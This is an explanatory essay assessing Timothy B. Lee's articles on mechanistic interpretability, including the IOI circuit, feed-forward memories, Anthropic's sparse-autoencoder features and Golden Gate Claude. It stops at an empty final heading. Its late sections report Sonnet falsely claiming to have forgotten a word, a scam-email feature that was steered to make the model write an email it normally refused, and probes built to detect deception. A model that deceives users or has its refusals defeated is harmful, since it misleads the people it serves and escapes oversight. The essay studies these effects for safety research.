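# Timothy B. Lee's explainers on mechanistic interpretability

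## 2023: How Lee and Trott explained the inside of a language model

Timothy B. Lee is an American journalist who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter that explains artificial intelligence to general readers. According to *About Me*, a short autobiography, Lee studied computer science under Ed Felten, earned a master's degree in 2010, and founded the newsletter in 2023 after years as a reporter at Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox. The newsletter's home page now lists more than 390,000 subscribers. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, written about four months after first trying ChatGPT, Lee promised explainers of how the technology works. Lee also planned to discuss the philosophical question of whether language models understand language as people do, and whether it matters.

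Two of Lee's articles introduce readers to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The field exists because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the model predicts the next word of a text well. The resulting model works, but its makers can't directly see how. In July 2023 Lee and Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, published *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, a primer on what researchers had worked out by then. In May 2024 Lee followed it with *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, about the "features" that the AI company Anthropic had found in one of its models.

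### Words as points on a map

Lee and Trott begin with the way a model represents a word, which is as a list of numbers called a word vector. The one they print for "cat" is 300 numbers long. Their analogy is a map. Washington sits at [38.9, 77] and New York at [40.7, 74], and anyone can tell from the numbers that the two are close. Word vectors do the same job in an imaginary space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the neighbours of "cat" include "dog", "kitten" and "pet". (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The primer leaves that to a footnote.)

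Because word vectors are lists of numbers, they can be added and subtracted. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a set of vectors from a network that had learned which words tend to occur together. Google's researchers took the vector for "biggest", subtracted "big", added "small", and got a result closest to the vector for "smallest". The primer's example with capitals is Berlin − Germany + France = Paris, and in 2024 Lee used Paris − France + Italy = Rome. The idea is that subtracting France from Paris leaves a vector that roughly means "capital of", and adding it to any other country gives that country's capital. The vectors also pick up prejudice from the training text, and in some sets doctor − man + woman gives nurse.

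The map is messier inside a working language model. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried such sums on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. For example, they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest vector among all the words in that task. This worked 47 percent of the time with the model's raw vectors, and 80 percent of the time after they passed every vector through a filter built from parts of the model that copy word meanings. They think the raw sums fail because a vector also contains interfering information about a word's spelling and grammatical form, which would mean that a word's place on Lee's map doesn't depend on meaning alone.

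### Layers and the running total

One fixed vector per word isn't enough, because "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A model therefore starts with a general-purpose vector for each word and revises it in stages, called layers. The largest version of GPT-3, the 2020 model on which Lee and Trott base their figures, has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. In their example, the model is given the text "John wants his bank to cash the". The first layer adds the information that "wants" and "cash" are verbs, and the second adds that "his" refers to John and that "bank" means a financial institution. They compare the spare room in these long vectors to "scratch space", where early layers store information for later ones. When a model processes a short story, the vector for "John" might record by the 60th layer that he is married to Cheryl and currently in Boise. Lee and Trott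 warn readers not to take the details of these stylised examples too seriously.

The 2023 diagram showed each layer passing its output to the next. Lee's 2024 redrawing is better. It shows each layer adding to, or subtracting from, a running total for each word, which researchers call the residual stream. If **x** is a word's vector before a step and **o** is what the step computes, the vector afterwards is **x** + **o**. Because the total is a sum, researchers can examine what any single part of the model contributed to it. They can also stop partway through the layers, apply the conversion that normally turns the final vector into a word, and see what the model would have predicted at that point.

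Both of Lee's articles call each layer "a transformer", which could confuse readers who go on to the research. There, "transformer" means the whole architecture, and one layer is a "transformer block", the term the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz use in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A "12-layer transformer" is therefore one model with twelve blocks.

### Attention, and why GPT-2 picks Mary

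Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, which Lee and Trott describe as a matchmaking service, information moves between words. For each word, the model computes a query vector, a sort of checklist of what would be useful, and a key vector, a checklist of what the word can provide. It compares each query with the keys by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. When the total is high, information flows from the word with the key to the word with the query. The query for "his" might amount to "seeking a noun for a male person", which matches the key for "John". Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, so it performs 9,216 of these operations to predict each word.

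The primer's real example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They asked how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Working backwards from the output, they ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, put one head's output from that run into the original run, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell.

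Lee and Trott describe nine heads. Two detect that the second "John" repeats the first. Four pass this on, steering the last three away from "John", and those three copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. This outline is right, but Lee and Trott mistakenly write that the middle group marks the vector of the second "John". In the paper, those heads read from the second "John" but write to the final word, "to", where they change what the copying heads look for.

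Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes, and the primer covers nine heads from three of those classes. Some of the missing heads provide a second way of spotting the repeated name. Others push *against* the right answer, perhaps as a hedge. Eight are backup heads, some of which do little name-copying until the regular copying heads are disabled. When the researchers disabled all three regular ones at once, the preference for "Mary" dropped by only 5 percent, so GPT-2 can do without the three most important of the primer's nine heads.

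The 26 heads don't fully explain how the model does the task. With every other head replaced by its average output, they reproduced 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name. But if the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model should hurt both equally. The researchers searched for sets of heads that broke this rule and found some that left a gap between the two almost as large as the full model's original preference. They also didn't try to explain the feed-forward steps, although GPT-2 small can't do the task if all of those after the first layer are disabled.

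Lee and Trott chose the example because it shows how hard the work is. They also ask how the model knew that a name should come next at all. If John gives "his keys to" someone at a restaurant, the next words are probably "the valet". The study can't answer this question because its main measure only compares "Mary" with "John", and replacing a head's output with its average preserves whatever is common to all the test sentences, including the fact that a name is due. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, but gives it an average probability of only 49 percent. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because it scores the predicted word rather than comparing two names.

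### The feed-forward step as a store of facts

After attention comes the feed-forward step, which handles each word's vector separately. It consists of neurons, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple function. In GPT-3 the 12,288 numbers of a word vector feed 49,152 hidden neurons, and these feed 12,288 output neurons. Every connection has a weight, so the count Lee and Trott give is easy to check:

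- 49,152 × 12,288 × 2 ≈ 1.2 billion weights in each feed-forward step
- 1.2 billion × 96 layers ≈ 116 billion weights, out of 175 billion in the whole model

(The second line uses the unrounded figure, 1.208 billion.) That is almost two-thirds of the model, which is typical. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that a standard layer with vectors of length *d* has 8*d*² weights in its feed-forward step and 4*d*² in attention.

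Geva and colleagues, most of them at Tel Aviv University, proposed reading all those weights as a memory in which each hidden neuron is one entry. A neuron's incoming weights, the key, measure how well the current vector fits some pattern. Its outgoing weights, the value, are what the neuron adds to the vector when the pattern fits. To test this, they sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to television shows. Most patterns up to layer 9 were shallow, often just a shared last word, while shared topics were more common from layer 10 on.

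Lee and Trott report these examples correctly but call the model a version of GPT-2. It was a different model, with 247 million parameters, that Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli built and trained on Wikipedia articles. That error hardly matters to a general reader. The claim that each neuron "matches a specific pattern" matters more, because the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and they saw only the texts that activated it most. Lee and Trott also suggest that what a neuron adds can often be thought of as a tentative guess at the next word, but the evidence for this is thin. Geva and colleagues compared the word each neuron's value favoured most with the word that actually followed in its top example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and agreement reached about 3.5 percent in the later layers. That is far above chance (0.0004 percent) but still too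 low to show that neurons generally make readable guesses. Hundreds of neurons are active at once in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the word the whole layer favoured most was one that no single neuron had ranked first. The interpretation of neurons as memories has still lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to it and compares it with the newer tool that Anthropic used in 2024.

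The third study, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), returns to the arithmetic on capitals. The researchers gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium a prompt that asks for the capital of France, supplies "Paris", and then asks for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the running total into a word. The early layers produced nonsense, later ones produced "Poland", and the 20th layer (number 19 in the paper, which counts from zero) produced "Warsaw", which stayed to the end. The feed-forward step of that layer made the switch by adding a single vector. All this happens at the last position in the prompt, the colon after the final "A", and the vector for the word "Poland" earlier in the prompt doesn't change. When a reader asked about this in the comments at Understanding AI, the reply was that the colon's vector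 ends up encoding "Warsaw", though nobody knows quite how.

Merullo and colleagues then saved the added vector and tested it on a different prompt. They fed the model meaningless repetitions of "table mug free China" and replaced the output of the last six feed-forward steps with the saved vector. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. This is the most striking result in the primer, but across the full list of countries the right capital became the model's first choice only 21.3 percent of the time, though its average rank improved from about tenth to third. In roughly 37 percent of cases the vector had little effect, and for Armenia the model produced Vienna. The method worked better for capitalizing words (53.5 percent) and worse for forming past tenses (7.8 percent). The researchers found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, where each item has its own answer. The primer's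 wording, that feed-forward layers "sometimes" work this way, fits these numbers. Lee was less careful in 2024, writing that the difference between Paris and France "maps any country to its capital" and that GPT-2 uses "this exact mechanism".

Lee and Trott conclude from these studies that attention heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt, while feed-forward steps supply what the model learned in training, rather like a database. The best support comes from Merullo and colleagues, who removed feed-forward steps in blocks, from the top layers down. They removed 24 from BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and is the only really large model in these studies. Accuracy fell by 17 percent when the model could copy a colour word straight from the prompt, and by 73 percent, to almost nothing, when it had to capitalise the word first. This separates copying from everything else. But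 capitalising a word doesn't require recalling a fact about the world, so "database" describes only part of what these steps do.

### Whether any of this is understanding

GPT-2 was already an old and small model in 2023, but Lee and Trott wrote in the primer that fully explaining even one of its predictions could take further months or years. They expected that understanding the inner workings of language models in general would take "years—perhaps decades".

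Lee and Trott decline to say whether models "truly" understand words, calling it a tension that may be impossible to resolve. They focus instead on performance. If a model reliably answers some type of question, and researchers have ruled out shortcuts such as having seen the answers in training, they consider that important whether or not it is called understanding. Their own example shows why shortcuts matter. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had found that GPT-4 correctly answered about 95 percent of questions about what a character in a story falsely believes, but small changes to such tests made GPT-3 do much worse, and Trott suspected that the models might be picking up accidental cues.

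One commenter at Understanding AI objected that the models "are NOT reasoning" and are "just doing math". On this view, GPT-2 never worked out that "John gave a drink to John" makes no sense, but absorbed the statistics of text in which people seldom write such sentences. The commenter cited the linguist Emily Bender, who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper with colleagues. In slides for a lecture at a Toronto hospital, Bender (2023) wrote that models "only mimic language use, without understanding". Other readers replied that one can also describe a brain with mathematics, and that the commenter had denied that the model understood a task and then described it as understanding the task.

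If "only statistics" means looking up which strings of words commonly follow which, the studies are evidence against the objection. Wang and colleagues filled their sentences with random names, places and objects, in far too many combinations for a table of remembered strings, and the heads they found respond to any repeated name. The vector that produced Warsaw also produced Beijing. But the commenter has the stronger case on the sentence about John. Lee and Trott wrote that nine heads let GPT-2 "figure out" that John giving John a drink makes no sense, but those heads only find a repeated name and avoid it, regardless of what the sentence says about drinks or giving. When the Redwood team inserted a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong person 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. A reader who had understood the story would not be confused by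 hearing that Mary had a good day. The shallow patterns in the lower layers of the Tel Aviv model also largely fit the objection.

Beckmann and Queloz think the later evidence, especially the features found in 2024, makes the purely statistical picture "increasingly untenable". They define understanding as grasping how things connect, then ask which mechanisms could supply it. They accept that crude shortcuts run alongside the better mechanisms in the same model, which fits GPT-2's handling of Mary and John rather well. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post about Bender's phrase, argues that the dispute persists because there is no clear definition, so some versions of the charge have been refuted while others still stand. Bender's own version depends on the difference between the form of language and its meaning. All three studies trace how a model gets from one piece of text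 to the next, so they don't settle whether that version is right.

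## May 2024: Lee's account of the features found in Claude

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model in its Claude 3 family. Ten days later Lee called it "a significant breakthrough". As in the primer, he describes a word as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. He adds that this vector is a sum of other vectors, called features, many of which stand for concepts that people can recognise. His examples are immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. The vector for a word in a guide to San Francisco might therefore combine a large amount of the bridge feature, a smaller amount of one for tourist attractions, and many others.

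Lee also thought the choice of model mattered. Much of the earlier research had used models like GPT-2, which are too small for practical work, whereas people were using Claude 3 Sonnet for real tasks. That is a fair point. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had shown only that the method worked on a single-layer model, and many feared that it wouldn't work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the same version of Sonnet that customers were using.

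The free part of Lee's article ends after a refresher on transformers. The following explanation of the method comes from Anthropic's paper, not from Lee.

### Why researchers turned away from single neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to find concepts by looking at neurons, which are the obvious place to start because they are actual parts of the model. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The language-model neurons in the Tel Aviv study also tended to match several patterns. When Anthropic graded the neurons and features of its one-layer model in 2023, the median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the grader couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

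The leading explanation was superposition. A flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and three-dimensional space has room for three. But if *almost* a right angle is good enough, a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and store many more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Each concept would slightly disturb the others, but this is tolerable if only a few concepts apply to any one word, and few sentences are about immunology, Python bugs and the Golden Gate Bridge all at once. According to this theory, a single neuron looks muddled because it contributes a little to representing many concepts, so researchers should look for the directions instead.

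### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns such directions from examples. Anthropic's researchers ran text through Sonnet, collected the word vectors at one layer, and trained the autoencoder to take each vector apart and put it back together. If **x** is the vector, the encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

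Here **e**ᵢ is a list of learned weights and *b*ᵢ is a learned constant. The dot is the same multiplication that compares queries with keys in the attention step. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on by some positive amount. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, together with a constant vector **c**:

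**x̂** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many words:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁‖**d**₁‖ + *f*₂‖**d**₂‖ + …)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The rest is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every word, and nobody could interpret the result. The penalty includes each direction's length, ‖**d**ᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce it by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

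A vector of two numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose the autoencoder has three directions, each of length 1: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals both 3A + 4B and 5C, so the reconstruction error is zero either way. The activations add up to 7 with A and B but 5 with C, so the loss is lower with C. If A meant "San Francisco", B meant "bridge" and C meant "Golden Gate Bridge", training would favour the one specific concept over the two general ones.

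There are infinitely many other exact answers, such as 1.5A + 2B + 2.5C, where the activations add up to 6. This matters for Lee's summary because when there are more directions than numbers in the vector, the vector alone doesn't determine which sum of features it "is". That depends on the penalty, which researchers chose because they expected a model's concepts to be sparse.

The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. With λ = 1, the best choice in the example is 4.5C rather than 5C, because an error of 0.25 plus a penalty of 4.5 gives a loss of 4.75 instead of 5. Autoencoders of this kind therefore underestimate how active their features are. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it does significant harm.

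### What Anthropic found in Sonnet

The researchers took their vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. This was also cheaper than working with the feed-forward step, which has more numbers per word. And because the residual stream is a running total, it gathers up concepts that several earlier layers have each written in part. They trained three autoencoders of different sizes:

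| Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column shows what the researchers call feature splitting, where one broad feature in a small dictionary (the set of directions an autoencoder has learned) becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active for the average word.

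Lee's examples are all in the paper. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and each time this feature was the most active on average. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Since the feature responds to several languages and to images, it can't depend on a particular string of words.

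The feature for coding errors took more work to identify. It responded to a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, and the researchers found that it also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme. It did not respond to the typo in an English sentence, but it did respond to code that divides by zero or adds text to a number, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. They also found features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines near the immunology feature, and one for legal immunity further away. Nearby features thus tend to have related meanings, like nearby words on the primer's map.

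Showing that features in general make sense is harder than finding good examples. For four features with simple meanings, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the proposed meanings very well and weak ones less so, but the researchers had picked these features because they were easy to interpret. Their comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons is more informative. Opus wrote an explanation of each one from some examples, then used the explanation to predict activations on other text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

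The features also weren't simply individual neurons. For 82 percent of the features the researchers sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The researchers couldn't measure well whether a feature responds every time its concept comes up.

### Testing the claim that vectors are sums of features

According to Lee, the study showed that Claude's vectors "can be understood as the sum of 'features'". The match was incomplete, with vectors rebuilt from the features accounting for at least 65 percent of the word-to-word variance in the originals.

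This remainder can matter a good deal to the model. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's own vectors with ones rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time usually left it predicting text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another researcher in the field, agreed but warned that such losses are hard to convert into computing power.

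Many concepts also have no feature of their own. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet had. A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

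Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the features belong to the model or to the particular autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they trained autoencoders on identical data and changed only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward step of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared.

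The result for Sonnet might be better, because most of these autoencoders used a newer design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no penalty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs on GPT-2. With the type Anthropic used, 81 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of reruns, against 52 percent for TopK with about the same number of active features. Its reconstruction was worse, however, explaining 83 percent of the variance instead of 89 percent. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries from different runs overlap less as they grow, and Sonnet's largest was about 2,000 times the size of those in the GPT-2 comparison. So it is hard to guess how many of Sonnet's features would reappear in a rerun.

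The disagreement between dictionaries is less arbitrary than it sounds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of the space in every run, as if two surveyors had drawn different grid lines over the same land. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, and the explanations of unstable features more often concerned word fragments or punctuation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), one example of continuing work on the problem, replaces the one-step encoder with a separate search for the best activations for each vector, which makes repeated runs agree more closely.

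High scores for readability are weak evidence that a feature matters to the model. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis showed "significant" brain activity. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and other tools can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this with a randomly initialised GPT-2, where some features had explanations that scored well, although few of those features reappeared in other runs. Anthropic had better evidence from steering, which means changing a feature and watching what the model does.

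Lee's words "can be understood as" are still reasonably accurate. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model truly uses. Concluding that Claude contains one fixed list of concepts, and that Anthropic had read it out, would go too far.

### The return of the neuron

The case for features also rested on the belief that neurons are unreadable, which several groups challenged in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped build the original case for superposition, made the boldest challenge in October.

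That case relied on an image model called InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a misreading, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things, but they covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

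For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) On this view, many neurons that look muddled have grown offshoots. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. This explanation is attractive, but it makes the 90 percent figure hard to pin down, because someone has to decide whether an offshoot is part of the same job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one counts.

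*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tests the idea in ways that rely less on judging what counts as one concept. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The study also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

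The first of those results may not be typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9 percent rise. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9 percent of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in Goodfire's test. Although the largest model needed a smaller share, it needed about twenty times as many neurons, so there is still much more to interpret in a larger model.

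In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, addressed the objections to neurons directly. Earlier researchers had mostly described a neuron by the text that activates it, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a name that the automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts usually depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

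This weakens Anthropic's 2024 comparison, in which Opus explained neurons based on the text that activated them. The "John" neuron would probably have scored badly on that test. But this doesn't reverse the comparison, because these neuron studies used open models rather than Claude 3 Sonnet.

Features would still be useful if neurons were readable, because they give a shorter description of what a word's vector contains. The vector in the residual stream is exactly the word's starting vector plus everything that the neurons and attention heads have added. This sum shows how the model built the vector, and it doesn't require training a second network. But halfway through GPT-3, it would include about 2.4 million neurons (49,152 in each of 48 layers), whereas Anthropic's approximation for Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per word.

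In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a model, with neurons for the feed-forward steps and features of several dimensions for the residual stream. In an image model, for instance, the representation of a rabbit might take up a small region, with its ears in one place and its face in another. Templeton and colleagues had already considered such features plausible in 2024. These features would also help explain why different autoencoders produce different results, since an autoencoder has to divide such a region into single directions and can do so in many ways.

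## May 2024: Golden Gate Claude and the uses Lee expected

Lee also told readers that boosting a feature changes Claude's behaviour "in the way you might expect". The example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of the chatbot that Anthropic opened to the public for a day. Anthropic said in its announcement that if you asked this version how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and if you asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in his blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, dated 24 May 2024, that he had asked it for pet pelican names and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

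The demonstration lasted about 24 hours, as Lee wrote, but it must have started two or three days after Anthropic released the research, not immediately as he said. The paper came out on Tuesday 21 May, and the announcement of the demonstration refers back to that Tuesday. Willison was using the model on the 24th and noted that it disappeared about 24 hours after its release.

### How Anthropic boosted the feature

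According to Lee, Anthropic added a Golden Gate Bridge vector to Claude's representation of every word. The procedure in the paper was slightly different. Templeton and colleagues held the feature at 10 times the highest activation they had seen for it in the autoencoder's training text. They did this for every token, but only in the residual stream at the middle layer. The later layers then processed the altered vectors as usual.

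If *f* and **d** are again the feature's activation and direction, and the researchers hold the feature at *a*, a word's vector **x** becomes:

**x** + (*a* − *f*)**d**

The part of **x** that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays the same. Suppose the feature's highest observed activation is 4, so the researchers hold it at 40, and **d** has length 1. A word where the feature was at 0 receives 40 units of the bridge vector, and a word where it was at 4 receives 36, so both end up at 40. Adding the same 40 units to every word, as Lee's wording suggests, would bring them to 40 and 44.

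Lee's version is a good approximation because the feature is at 0 for almost every word, but it omits that the researchers usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results. This may be because related features tend to be active together and the researchers were changing only one. When they set a feature to around 100 times its normal maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the strength used in the public version.

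### What changing a feature can prove

A feature could respond to the bridge every time and still have no effect on the model's output. Lee's co-author Trott makes this point in a later explainer of mechanistic interpretability, which recommends Lee's article on Claude. Trott compares the problem to brain scanning, where a region may be active during a task without contributing to it. Changing the feature and watching the output is a much better test. A question about $10 has nothing to do with a bridge, so if the bridge appears in the answer when researchers change only that feature, the change must have caused it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic concluded that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

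The experiments on code are more convincing than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment because they test a more specific prediction. When the researchers set the code-error feature to 3 times its maximum, Sonnet reported an error in correct code. At minus 5 times, it ignored a real bug and gave the result that the correct code would have produced. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. When the researchers held it at 5 times its maximum and showed Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum, a mistake that a vague association with arithmetic wouldn't produce.

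Even so, a feature can pass this kind of test with an incomplete label. One feature responds to text about gender disparities in professions, and the researchers labelled it "gender bias awareness". When they boosted it, Sonnet used only "she" and "her" to complete a sentence about a nurse, then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. The feature made the answer more stereotyped and also prompted a comment on the stereotype, so neither "bias" nor "awareness of bias" fully describes it.

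Researchers also learn little from boosting about what a feature does at normal strength, because the later layers receive vectors unlike those they usually process. Switching off a feature that is already active is more informative. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Yet the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active in the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that judging a feature's importance by its activity alone can be misleading.

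### Lee's hopes for safety tools

Lee noted that Anthropic had found features associated with deception, bombs and bioweapons, and racism. He thought the research might one day help developers catch a model behaving badly, and possibly stop it from doing so. He was right to be cautious, because Templeton and colleagues said that they had not shown any feature to be "actually useful for safety", and that knowing about lies is different from telling them. For example, a model needs some representation of lying to follow a crime novel.

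They did try one small case of detection and correction. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer can't do on request, and Sonnet wrote that it had. Just before that answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When they raised the feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet repeated the word and wrote that it couldn't really forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. This is encouraging, but it is only a single prompt. Steering can also make a model less safe. With a scam-email feature at 10 times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a scam email in response to a request it normally refused.

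### Detection: features against simpler probes

The main alternative for detection is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise something, such as deception, from a model's internal vectors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes that used the ordinary vectors of Google's open model Gemma-2-27B with probes that used autoencoder features from the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. On most datasets and with most types of probe, the probes that used features scored the same on average or slightly worse. The main exception was the "harm-pressure" setting, where features improved some scores, apparently by separating deception from overlapping signals about safety. The study tested features at only one layer because of the computation required.

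This result makes sense because an autoencoder computes its features from the vector, so they can't contain any information that the vector lacks. They can only make the information easier to use, and some of it gets lost. Still, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an earlier test on synthetic data about bioweapons, in which probes on features sometimes beat ordinary ones when they combined evidence from several tokens. It also cites another group that reported an advantage for features.

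But these comparisons assume that researchers already know what they are looking for and have examples of it. An autoencoder produces millions of candidate features without researchers specifying what to find. Templeton and colleagues point out that they might never have thought to look for internal conflict in the forgetting test. I expect features to be most useful for this kind of exploration, and probes to replace them once the target is clear.

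### Prevention: what steering costs

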